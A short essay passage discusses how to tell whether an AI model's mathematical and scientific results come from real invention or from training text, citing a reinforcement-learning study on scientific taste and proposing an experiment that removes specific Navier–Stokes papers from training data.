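Tong and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they used reinforcement learning to teach a model scientific taste. Feedback clearly improved the model's judgement of which of two papers had more citations. Extra attempts can't show whether it already had this ability before training, because repeated guesses between two papers will soon include the right one. Long proofs are a better test, since a random guess has almost no chance of passing the check. Only OpenAI can make the comparison for the model behind its October manuscripts as long as that model remains unreleased.

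A third test would remove particular texts. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could train a model without the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa or anything that discusses it, and delete the same texts from the stored internet. If the agents still found the layering technique, they would have invented a method as well as applied one. If they failed repeatedly but succeeded once someone restored the dissertation, the method would have come from text. Retraining a leading model for one experiment would be extremely expensive, but researchers could try this with a smaller model and an easier theorem.
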